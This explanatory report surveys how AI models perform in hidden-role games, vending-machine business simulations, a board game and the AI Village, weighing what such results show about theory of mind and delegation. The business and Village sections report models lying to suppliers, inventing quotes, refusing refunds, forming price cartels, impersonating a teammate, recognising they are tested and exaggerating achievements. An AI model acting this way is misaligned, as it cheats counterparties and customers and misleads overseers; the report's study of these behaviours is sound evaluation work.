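The Undertaker announced that Harper's information "was real", and Harper became the most trusted player at the table. The evil team won. The deception was sophisticated because Alex used true evidence from an honest opponent to support a lie about where Harper's knowledge came from. To do this, he had to predict what the good players would think Harper knew. The trick works only while good players assume that a Demon would rarely give up a minion. A more careful town would have noticed that the accusation fitted both an honest Investigator and a Demon willing to sacrifice a partner.

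In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played evil against Claude Opus 4.6, and the good players had correctly identified the Demon. One minion would become the new Demon if the old one died, so she joined the calls to execute him. She proposed that if the game continued afterwards, the town should execute the player who claimed to be the Saint. She argued that this would mean the first victim had been innocent and the supposed Saint had misled everyone. The good team loses immediately if it executes a real Saint. The Saint, who was telling the truth, accepted the deal.

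Patel also sees limits in current models' planning and reasoning over long stretches. Neither scheme contradicts this, since each took only a few steps and began with an existing opportunity. A minion who arranged a false history over several days, while several opponents changed their minds, would be stronger evidence of long-range planning.

### Other leaderboards and their margins

Clocktower Radio runs the same game with eight players. On 1 May 2026, before Astra and Opus 5.5 existed, its ratings included these:

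| Model | Rating | Won as good | Won as evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1747 ± 105 | 76% | 74% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1743 ± 101 | 88% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1700 ± 78 | 82% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 1698 ± 61 | 76% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1678 ± 91 | 73% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1636 ± 77 | 68% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (medium effort) | 1561 ± 50 | 62% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1406 ± 71 | 54% | 23% |
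| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1227 ± 92 | 13% | 37% |

The margins are 95% intervals. The margin on the difference between two ratings is roughly the square root of the sum of their squared margins, so Kimi's 111-point lead over Opus 4.6 has a margin of about 130. The order of the top models could easily change, but their lead over Haiku 4.5 is safe. The same reasoning supports Patel's main result. Even if Astra and Opus 4.6 each had a margin of 141 points, the widest on this board, their 430-point gap would be more than twice its margin.

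A single rating also doesn't show how a model's results differ between the good and evil sides. Kimi and MiMo have nearly equal ratings, but Kimi won more often as evil and MiMo more often as good. Part of that difference may be luck, since there were only 34 and 26 matches.

Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* reports that all models improved significantly after the scaffold required them to consider several possible explanations of the game so far, even the thinking models that might have done this anyway. The game also helps liars a little. In a match shown on Clocktower Radio's *Game Detail* page, the automated storyteller told the Demon three roles that were safe to claim, so the Demon did not have to work out which lies nobody could contradict.

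Werewolf is a simpler game in which villagers try to find the hidden werewolves, who kill a villager each night. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places on Kaggle's Werewolf leaderboard on 22 January. Kelly works for Google DeepMind, which makes both models and set up the platform with Kaggle. The ranking is also older than any of the models in Patel's two games. On Clocktower Radio, Gemini 3 Flash was clearly behind GPT-5.2, which was already available in January, so success at Werewolf does not guarantee success at a more complicated game of the same type.

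Kelly also announced a two-player poker tournament, with the final leaderboard due on 4 February. Poker would be a useful contrast because it rewards bluffing and calculation but involves no discussion.

An earlier Werewolf ranking, from 2025, put GPT-5 clearly first among seven models. Foaster had each pair play ten matches and rated the models separately as wolves and as villagers, which helps distinguish skill at deceiving from skill at detecting deception. But ten matches are too few to compare two models precisely, since a 7–3 result is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. Each model played wolves in roughly 30 matches, which gives an average player's rating a margin of error of about 130 points. Kimi K2's wolf rating of 1168 is therefore indistinguishable from Grok 4's 1134.

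In one of Foaster's games, Kimi K2 showed a basic failure to track who knows what. It was playing a wolf called Hugo. On the first day, after a night without deaths, Hugo wondered aloud why the wolves had chosen Alice, treating a secret as common knowledge. Alice asked how he knew. Only the wolves and the Witch, a villager with a potion that saves the victim, could have known. Hugo then claimed to be the Witch, which gained him some time before the real Witch poisoned him.

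### Errors that decide games

Some models lose because they don't follow the rules rather than because they play badly, and this can distort a ranking. *MINDGAMES* (2026), which is unrelated to the persuasion task of the same name, describes the largest case, a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Seventy-six teams submitted 944 agents, which played 29,571 games of four kinds: a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, Colonel Blotto (dividing troops among battlefields), Codenames (giving one-word clues to a partner) and Secret Mafia, a six-player game similar to Werewolf.

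In Secret Mafia, a small group of agents made so many errors that they skewed the results. Errors matter more in games with more players, because any player might make one. If each of six players had a 10% chance of a serious error, 47% of games would contain at least one. An agent might then win because of an opponent's error, and its rating would rise as if it had won through skill. The competition used TrueSkill, a system that changes ratings more after surprising results, so an agent would gain most when a highly rated opponent failed. An agent that played poorly but never broke a rule could therefore overtake a more skilled one.

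The organisers concluded that the Secret Mafia ranking reflected the ability to survive other agents' errors as much as strategic skill. They considered the Prisoner's Dilemma and Colonel Blotto rankings more reliable, with Codenames in between. Many of the best agents relied on software that structured their decisions, so the rankings compare whole systems and are weak evidence about the underlying models.

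Clocktower Radio prevents many such errors by offering players only the moves that are valid at that moment. This doesn't help with players who follow the rules but reason badly. *hidden role games as a trusted model eval* reports that GPT-5 mini understood the rules and the software of a hidden-role game but missed very simple inferences. Beating such players is weak evidence of skill. The same project tests other models in games with GPT-5 mini players whose win rates are already known, and the MINDGAMES organisers have released a fixed set of agents that make few errors. Both methods give every new model the same opponents, unlike a leaderboard where the opponents change.

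### Teams of identical copies

Patel's teams each consist of copies of one model, which makes it clear which model deserves credit for a win. But this may also make teamwork easier, since copies can readily predict each other, as with Lin and Hou's poker players and the two copies of GloVe. Copies may also make the same mistakes. If one good player accepts the claim that only an honest Investigator could have known about Alex, the others may accept it for the same reason, while a mixed team might include a player that objects.

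The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Lupu and colleagues found that language models did no better in Decrypto with copies of themselves than with other models, although they tested older and mostly smaller models. In Foaster's games, similar play sometimes exposed two wolves. Two copies of Grok 4 defended each other so promptly, and with such similar arguments, that a village of Qwen3 models noticed and eliminated both. None of these games shows how well a model would work with people or unfamiliar models on its team.

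### Reluctance to lie

A model that refuses to lie will often lose as an evil player, even if it understands the other players well. Ackerman found that the newest models lied less than their predecessors in the container game, so the most honest models could look less able than they are.

Comparing a model's win rates on the good and evil teams gives a rough check on whether it is unwilling to deceive. On Clocktower Radio, good teams won 60% of all games and evil teams 40%, so an ordinary model should win about 20 points more often as good. The gap was 26 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 29 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Those gaps are fairly large, but Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on had a gap of 32 points, and MiMo had one of 30. The win rates are therefore not good evidence that Claude models were unusually unwilling to deceive, and Opus 5.5 deceived readily in Patel's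 game.

The gap could also mean that a model is willing to lie but bad at it. Researchers cannot separate the two explanations with a game that assigns sides. In LieCraft, a hidden-role game by Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, players choose their own side, so researchers can observe what a model prefers as well as how well it plays.

### Games chosen after the fact

Patel and Foaster both picked out games because they were striking. Among hundreds of games, a few will contain schemes that look brilliant even if most attempts fail, and a lucky move is easy to describe afterwards as part of a plan. Foaster also calls Kimi K2 a "high-variance showman" based on a small number of matches. Hidden-role games are popular with people, so the models' training data may include strategy guides that describe sacrificing a partner.

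The private messages make Patel's example stronger evidence than an ordinary anecdote. In them, Alex explained the plan before the vote and named the role that could confirm the accusation, so the scheme was deliberate. The example cannot show how often models think of such a plan or how often it works.

In Clocktower Radio's 1,322 games, a minion took over from a dead Demon 114 times, so the Saint who accepted the minion's deal in Patel's game overlooked a fairly common event. Good teams also executed the Saint 61 times, a mistake that normally loses the game immediately.

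## What the abilities contribute when one agent works alone for a long time

Players of Blood on the Clocktower know that some of the others are lying, but an agent that runs a business for a year isn't warned that anyone will lie to it. Some of the people it deals with want to cheat it and others only want a refund, and it also has to keep the shelves stocked. If it makes money, the reason may be that it read people well, planned well, or was willing to do things that other models refuse to do.

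### How to measure a long task

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's "50%-task-completion time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half of the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take skilled people two hours, however long the model itself takes.

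In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks double about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The older tasks were too short to measure this; according to METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026), most took people eight hours or less.

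In a software task, a model has to work out what the person who set it wanted, but usually nobody haggles with the model or tries to mislead it. A business involves more minds:

- Suppliers know how low they would go on price, and some of them cheat.
- Customers decide what to buy, complain, and sometimes try to talk the seller into a bad deal.
- Rivals react to the agent's prices and may offer deals of their own.
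- The person who set the task has wishes that the instructions don't fully cover.

### A simulated year of business

*Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, includes most of these. A model starts with $500 and a vending machine, and its score is the money in its bank account after a year. It searches for suppliers, orders by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets the prices. It pays $2 a day for the machine, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

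Even honest suppliers bargain hard. Others quote unreasonable prices, or attract the buyer with a good deal and then switch to a worse one. Deliveries may arrive late, reliable suppliers may go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week, so a model can learn much of what sells from its own sales figures without thinking about what customers want.

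A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. If one message in 1,000 contained a mistake that ruined the business, only 5% of runs would last 3,000 messages, so a successful model has to avoid or repair nearly all of its serious mistakes. Andon Labs found that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by searching for better suppliers. Of these habits, only negotiation clearly depends on reasoning about another mind.

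The table combines the standings with data from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). Each balance is an average over five or six runs in which the model had no rivals.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs observed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
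| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented competing quotes and ignored refund requests |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deceptive |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Deceptive |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | – |

Opus 5 set a record in July 2026 with an average of $11,182, but the margin of error is about $2,100 either way, so its lead over Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.7 could be luck. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is much larger. All of them made far less than the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs has estimated a good strategy would make, which is four times Astra's result.

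### Trusting suppliers and lying to them

GPT-5.1, from late 2025, did badly on this test. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs' explanation that the model had "too much trust in its environment and its suppliers". The model once paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. It also bought cans of soda for $2.40 and energy drinks for $6.

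The examples are at least as much evidence of careless planning as of weak theory of mind. Too much trust may partly have been a failure to read other people, but two precautions that require no insight into the seller could have helped. A second quote would have shown that $2.40 was expensive, and a rule against paying before the order was settled might have prevented the other loss.

Newer models often do the deceiving themselves. In one run, Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda. Thirteen steps later, it told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for but failed to get. The new supplier matched the false price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the real prices by about 0.79 and claimed that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts.

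Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context (the text it can currently see) or if its reasoning shows it made the number up. This standard makes the examples better evidence of deception than most stories about lying models.

The lie about the soda works because the new supplier can't see what the old one charged. A false-belief task depends on the same kind of gap in knowledge. But claiming to have a cheaper offer is a standard bargaining tactic, and a model could copy it without considering what this supplier believes. Telling different lies to different suppliers, depending on what each could check, would be stronger evidence of theory of mind.

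Lying is not necessary for a high score, since Astra earned the most without it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 was less deceptive and less successful than its predecessors. It may have earned less because other agents took advantage of it, rather than because it was honest, since Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 describes weak resistance to adversarial agents.

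These results also suggest that honesty is not a lasting trait of a model family. Andon Labs used GPT models as its example of success without misconduct until GPT-6 Sol, which is from the same generation as Astra, lied to suppliers.

### Price fixing

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and cooperate, but each gets its own score. Inc. Russia, a business publication, describes games between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The models knew that their rivals were AIs but not which ones, because they all used human names. They could complain to management, which accepted complaints but never acted on them.

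Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus matched the new price the next day. Sol then asked management to intervene, fine Opus or disqualify it.

Whether undercutting pays depends on how the others respond. Suppose 30 customers a day buy from the cheapest machine, or divide equally among three machines that charge the same. At $2.15, each machine earns 10 × $0.65 = $6.50 a day. A machine that cuts its price by a cent earns 30 × $0.64 = $19.20 that day, a gain of $12.70. If the others match the cut and stop there, each machine earns $6.40 a day and the one that cut first stays well ahead. If a price war drives the price down to $1.60, each earns $1 a day, and the gain is gone by the third day at that price. Sol needed to predict the response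 to know whether to break the agreement. Its complaint suggests that it had not planned for an obvious reply, although the complaint could also have been a tactic.

Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. It broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi, though a model that makes more agreements also has more to break. It offered rivals wholesale discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. This requires more skill than proposing a higher price, because Opus had to find something each rival wanted or feared. Opus 5 earned the $11,182 in solo runs, so none of these dealings with rivals contributed to it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) mistakenly places those earnings in competitive play.

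The same is true of Opus 4.6 and its $8,018. In the Arena, it got its rivals to raise the price of water to $3, and sold them chocolate bars at a large markup when they badly needed stock. Futurism also reports that it sent competitors to expensive suppliers and months later denied having done so. The referrals are good evidence that it tracked what others knew, because they would only fool someone who hadn't seen the suppliers' prices. The denial is more ambiguous, since Opus may have lied or its earlier messages may no longer have been in its context.

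In another game, the Chinese model GLM-5 reportedly posed as a Claude model's teammate and got it to reveal its strategy. This would also exploit something the other player didn't know, in this case who was writing to it. But it shows a willingness to deceive too, and Claude's mistake was again misplaced trust.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price fixing when it played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. That plan shows both strategic reasoning and a disposition to dominate. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 runs for Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 also had 12 runs, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

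The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is better evidence of a difference in disposition. Opus 5 joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 joined none in its four. If the two models had the same tendency, a split this clean would arise less than 1% of the time. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected the idea about thirty times, so it plainly recognized that it could collude. However, it faced different rivals, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, neither of which colluded, so it may have had fewer willing partners. Affonso's cooperation rates would not have predicted the change, because they measured how often models cooperate with the other player, and a cartel is cooperation at the customers' expense.

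Sol won three of those four games. The table compares each model's average in the Arena with its solo average:

| Model | Solo | Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

Opus lost the least when rivals arrived, which might suggest that it reads them well. But this is weak evidence, because there were only four games and a business that sells more also has more sales to lose.

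The instructions probably also affect how the models behave. In the solo test, the models are told that only their year-end bank balance counts. According to *Andon Labs*, a third-party page summarising the company's tests of Claude models, underperforming agents were threatened with shutdown in the Arena prompt for Claude Mythos Preview. These tests therefore show how models behave under strong pressure to make money, and a model that lies in them might not lie for an employer who asked it to be fair.

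### A model that suspected everyone

Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) relays Andon Labs' account of Claude Fable 5.2, which came twelfth in November. Fable recognised the test and recalled from the paper about it that each product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a fixed price sensitivity. It took a supplier's going out of business for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions, and it suspected that its trading partners were fake. Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly.

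Fable was largely right about the test's designers, who had included dishonest suppliers and demands for refunds. But a model that knows a supplier is simulated can still get a better price by ordering more. GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much, and Fable seems to have had the opposite problem. The account doesn't show that suspicion caused Fable's small orders, though, and the earlier Fable 5.1 also scored low.

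A model's disposition is also harder to judge when the model knows it is being tested. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers acknowledged that the models in the July games knew they were in a simulation. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replied that people generally know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has shown that current models do.

### Real customers

Real customers sometimes try to manipulate the seller for fun, whereas simulated ones buy things and complain. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), agents were by then running seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes an early one at Anthropic, where a Claude model called Claudius lost money at first and let employees goad it into steep discounts.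 In another trial, at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, an agent that started with $1,000 ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

These agents used older models, and newer ones may resist such customers better. But a high score in Vending-Bench 2 doesn't show that they do, because its customers don't bargain the way the office workers did.

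Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has models invent businesses and run them with real money. In early December 2026, all 15 businesses on its page were losing money, with losses ranging from $18 to $503, and they had made 12 sales between them. To run a business, a model has to judge what strangers will pay for, which it can't simply look up. However, most new businesses lose money at first, so these figures are weak evidence that the models misjudged their customers.

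### A long game with no rivals

Newer models have improved at both planning and tracking what others know, so either could explain a rising vending score. A long task without other minds helps separate the two. One such task is Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. In Epoch AI's version, a model can complete up to 21 objectives over five in-game days. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours, so the usual ten playthroughs take 20 to 40 hours, about as long as the longest tasks METR can measure.

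Only the last two playthroughs count, and the model can use the others to practise and take notes. The notes matter because its context fills up several times per playthrough, and the software then replaces the older text with a summary.

The main difficulty is fatigue. Creatures and obstacles remove cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), published in July, compares how well different players managed this:

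| Player | Cards lost to fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

The models did not improve over 30 playthroughs. They tried few different decks, although the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. When Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

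That result was soon out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have scored above the median human on average and occasionally matched the best. The human scores come from 13 people the researchers recruited through their own networks. Astra's jump in score involved a card that let it avoid much of the problem of fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the card without realising its full potential, but the best human player had also exploited it. Epoch AI called this legitimate but banned the card in September so that the test would measure more than one trick. Astra's published score comes from games without the card.

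Models now also learn from practice. Epoch AI measures this by comparing a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score when it gets only two. Around July, the difference was zero or negative. By October, it was five objectives for Claude Opus 5.5 in one version of the test, and two or three for other leading models.

Nobody in this game lies or has beliefs to track, so the earlier models' failure to learn cannot be a failure of theory of mind. An independent audit found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant stories. Such poor note-keeping could also make a model forget which supplier cheated it, even if it had fully understood the supplier at the time.

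Astra has done very well in card games, Clocktower, the vending simulation and this game. Better planning could explain much of that, and so could the general strategic ability that Shadarevian and colleagues describe. But learning from practice doesn't fully explain success in business, because Opus 5.5 gained so much from practice in this game and still earned less than Opus 5 as a vendor. Andon Labs could directly test how much dealing with other minds matters by rerunning Vending-Bench with honest suppliers who charge fixed prices. Planning would account for most of any gap between models that remained, and the way they deal with suppliers would account for the part that disappeared.

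### The AI Village

The AI Village gives models open-ended goals in the real world. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and email, and they share a group chat. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky describes 19 models that pursued 16 goals between April and December, each for 20 to 80 hours. The agents raised about $2,000 for charity, brought 23 people to an event in a park and recruited 39 participants for an experiment, though it lacked a control group.

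Tekofsky found that models from different developers behaved very differently. Claude agents led on nearly every goal but exaggerated their achievements. OpenAI's agents often abandoned the assigned goal to work on spreadsheets. Gemini agents tended to assume that the system was broken. Gemini 2.5 Pro was only clicking in the wrong place, but for two weeks it believed it was trapped, and it published a plea for help.

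Some of these habits disappeared in later models. By the end of the year, GPT-5.2 had not abandoned its goals in favor of spreadsheets, and Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks. The habits may therefore be more typical of particular versions than of model families.

Several failures involved what other people wanted. The agents sent thank-you emails to be kind, but some recipients regarded them as spam. Gemini 3 Pro had the goal of emptying its inbox and archived every message at once, which satisfied the wording of the goal but probably not its purpose. Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to promote their projects, most with invented claims about partnerships or users. These agents may have understood the recipients well enough but lacked scruples, or they may have lost track of what was true.

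*More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) describes a second charity fundraiser. The newer agents made several websites, a quiz and a promotional video, but raised only $510. Tekofsky mainly attributes this to people being less interested. In 2025, people could join the chat and help the agents, and those who followed along were the main donors. In 2026, only agents could use the chat, and an AI-run fundraiser was no longer a novelty.

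The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AIs, a poor audience for fundraising. On one blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. An agent that considered who might donate would have spent more time on people. But the agents had just spent a week interacting with other agents outside the Village, so they may have been continuing a habit from that task rather than showing a general inability to think about donors.

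### What anecdotes can establish

Tekofsky calls the events in the Village "existence proofs". One well-documented case is enough to show that a model can do something. Documented cases now show that language models sometimes form cartels and invent quotes, at least in simulations.

A single case doesn't show how often a behaviour occurs. Researchers also need to count the times it could have occurred but didn't. The Village team reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent stated an intention to fabricate something and then did so, or about one in 1,700 summaries. The agents also made many false claims without stating any such intention, so the overall rate of fabrication must be higher.

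A few runs leave a lot of uncertainty about how often a model colludes, even when every run has the same result. Opus 5.5 joined no cartels in four games, but a model that colludes in half of its games would do the same about 6% of the time. Opus 5 colluded in all six of its games, which a model that colludes in nine games out of ten would do slightly more than half the time.

Explaining why one model differs from another is harder still. The models, the chat rules, the audience and the novelty all changed between the two fundraisers, so the lower total is almost no evidence about which models are more persuasive. The Village also runs only one copy of each model, with a memory that builds up over months. Gemini 3.1 once noted some discussion threads to avoid because agents were only talking to themselves there. When it later compressed its memory, the note became a warning about "context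 collapse within the simulation". A fresh copy without that note might never mention the idea, so an observer who saw only the later behaviour might mistake the effect of one note for a general tendency in Gemini models towards conspiracy theories.

Other agents can also distort the comparison. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and the other agents in the Village spent more than eight hours on it, so their results that week partly reflected o3's mistake. In a few trials, a single agent given one of the Village's goals was typically about as effective as the whole group.

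## What the abilities contribute when agents work with other agents

Agents gain from working together only if each learns what it needs from the others. In a common arrangement, a lead agent splits up a task and hands the parts to sub-agents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that a new teammate can read the project's files and the note the lead writes for it, but not the rest of the lead's conversation.

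The lead agent is like Ackerman's player whose teammate was out of the room, except that its teammate has missed much more. By the time it delegates, the lead may have read dozens of files, ruled out several approaches and learned what the user dislikes. It has to work out which of these things the receiver needs to know but doesn't.

### A handover note that fails and one that succeeds

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a real failure. A lead agent told its sub-agents to "research the semiconductor shortage". One of them looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The lead had read the user's question and knew that several agents were working on it, but the sub-agents had only that four-word instruction.

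An invented note for one of the sub-agents shows what was missing:

> The user is deciding whether to sign a long contract for car chips and wants to know how the 2021 shortage ended. Find out when the five largest carmakers returned to full production. Use company reports where you can. Another agent is covering current supply, so stop at the end of 2023. Return one line per company with a date and a link, and mark any date you could not confirm.

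This note has the four things Anthropic recommends including: an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits. It also gives the reason for the request, as Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* advises people to do when they write to the model, which otherwise has to infer why they are asking. The sentence about the other agent prevents the duplicated searches, because a sub-agent could not infer from the topic alone that another agent was covering the present.

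The lead could write such a note by filling in a form with four headings, but it would still have to work out which of its facts the receiver lacks. Anthropic says that after long tasks, Fable 5 can write summaries that refer to thinking the reader never saw or use labels it made up while working. Young children make a similar mistake when they answer as if Murat knew where his chocolate was.

An agent also writes handover notes to its successor when its context fills up. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* lists what these notes should keep, including the approaches the agent rejected and why, the user's exact constraints, and anything still unresolved. In the AI Village, notes often left out that kind of information. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes agents that recorded their conclusions but not their doubts, so their successors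 treated the conclusions as settled. In one case, a charity politely turned down a tool the agents had built. The agents recorded the reply as a sign that the tool was useful, and by the end of the campaign they were telling others that the charity's staff used it to check more than 100 million people.

### How models brief other agents

Anthropic says Fable 5 delegates more readily and more dependably than its predecessors. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra may delegate less often than users want, and that its messages to other agents may contain grammar or spacing errors. Both companies suggest prompts that change how much the model delegates, so the tendency to delegate is at least partly a disposition.

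How often agents delegate also varies within one developer's models. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents reviewed large collections of files and wrote a one-page brief. Claude Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of 100 runs and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in 74, while Claude Opus 5 and the agents running in OpenAI's and Google's own software never did. Every collection fitted into every model's context, so an agent that did all the reading itself wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

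*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the quality of the notes. Seven models built AI agents for a simulated business. In the study's scaffold, a lead agent interviews the customer and then briefs a coding sub-agent that sees only the lead's written instructions. In about 10% of builds, the exact names of the data fields did not reach the sub-agent. This happened more often with weaker models and never with the strongest.

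A small error in a name can make the whole product fail. One agent built by Claude Haiku 4.5 expected a field called "message" when the platform sent "messages", and it failed before serving any customers. Srivastava and colleagues do not say whether a bad handover caused this error. A name can also be lost through a failure of memory, since a lead agent that has forgotten it can't pass it on, however well it understands the receiving agent.

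The lead in these tests also lacked information that someone else had. A simulated customer revealed its detailed requirements only when asked, and Claude Opus 5 drew out 65% of them. People drew out 83% on average in 13 recorded attempts. They kept asking questions while they worked, whereas the agents mostly asked first and then built. People also asked more than the models did in the persuasion task by Moore and colleagues.

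Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MS-Eval*, compared eight models from several developers on when they delegate and to whom. The researchers wrote an ideal plan for each of 166 office tasks, 77 of which needed no help. A model's score multiplies its agreement with the plans, *F*, by the average benefit of delegating:

$$\text{score} = F \times \frac{U_p + U_e + U_c}{3}$$

The three *U* terms compare a model's success, speed and cost when it delegates with its results when it works alone, and each is 50% if delegation makes no difference. GLM-5.3 had the highest score, 24.6%, which a model would get by matching about half of the plans and gaining nothing overall from delegation. Most of the open models (whose weights anyone can download) succeeded more often and worked faster when they delegated, but cost more. The two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, succeeded less often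 when they delegated and also cost more.

This ranking is weak evidence of which model understands its sub-agents best. A model that already succeeds alone has less to gain from sub-agents, although that can't explain why the closed models got worse. The scaffold may be part of the reason, because Ding and colleagues built theirs on software from the developer of Kimi. Scaffolds mattered in AppSci-Bench, where GPT-5.5 scored 11.9% in the researchers' software and 33.3% in OpenAI's, which didn't enforce the same budget limits.

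Giving a model information about the models it works with may not be enough to improve the results. *DecisionBench* (2026) let 11 models delegate work to each other and varied the information they received about the others. The quality of the finished work stayed about the same, and perfect delegation would have scored 15 to 31 percentage points higher.

One user's report from May 2026, shadowsong27's *AI Log 1*, directly compares how Claude and GPT write notes. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each briefed the same cheaper model on a database project. Claude wrote 896 lines in two notes, and the work passed its first review. GPT wrote 254 lines, and the work needed four reviews. For instance, GPT had described one column in general terms, and the cheaper model chose the wrong data type. Even so, the AI judge slightly preferred the final code from GPT's side, because the failed reviews had exposed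 problems that went unnoticed in Claude's run. With one project and one run each, the report illustrates how notes can differ but can't show how the two model families usually write them.

### Shared software projects

Agents of equal rank have no lead to give them orders, so they have to work out for themselves what the others are doing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reported several experiments on such groups. The experiments compare only generations of Claude, so they can show whether these skills improve from one generation to the next, but not whether Claude is better at them than GPT or Gemini.

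In one experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game together. They had a forum and a shared code repository, and their proposed changes had to be merged into the main version. Anthropic tracked the share of proposals that agents merged and used a sharing score to measure how much they worked on the same files. Suppose an agent wrote 90 of the 100 lines in one file and 10 of the 100 in another. Others wrote 10% of the first file and 90% of the second, so the agent's sharing score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

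Groups of 80 Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents each made about 900 proposals but merged few of them, because the proposals often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their proposals, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their proposals.

Anthropic's documentation advises giving each teammate separate files, so avoiding each other's files isn't obviously a failure. Agents that do this have fewer chances to collide, but also less need to predict what the others will do. Sonnet 5's result is therefore better evidence of coordination than Opus 4.8's merge rate, though it didn't lead to a better product. All the games were bad, and assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference.

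### Whom to believe and when to speak up

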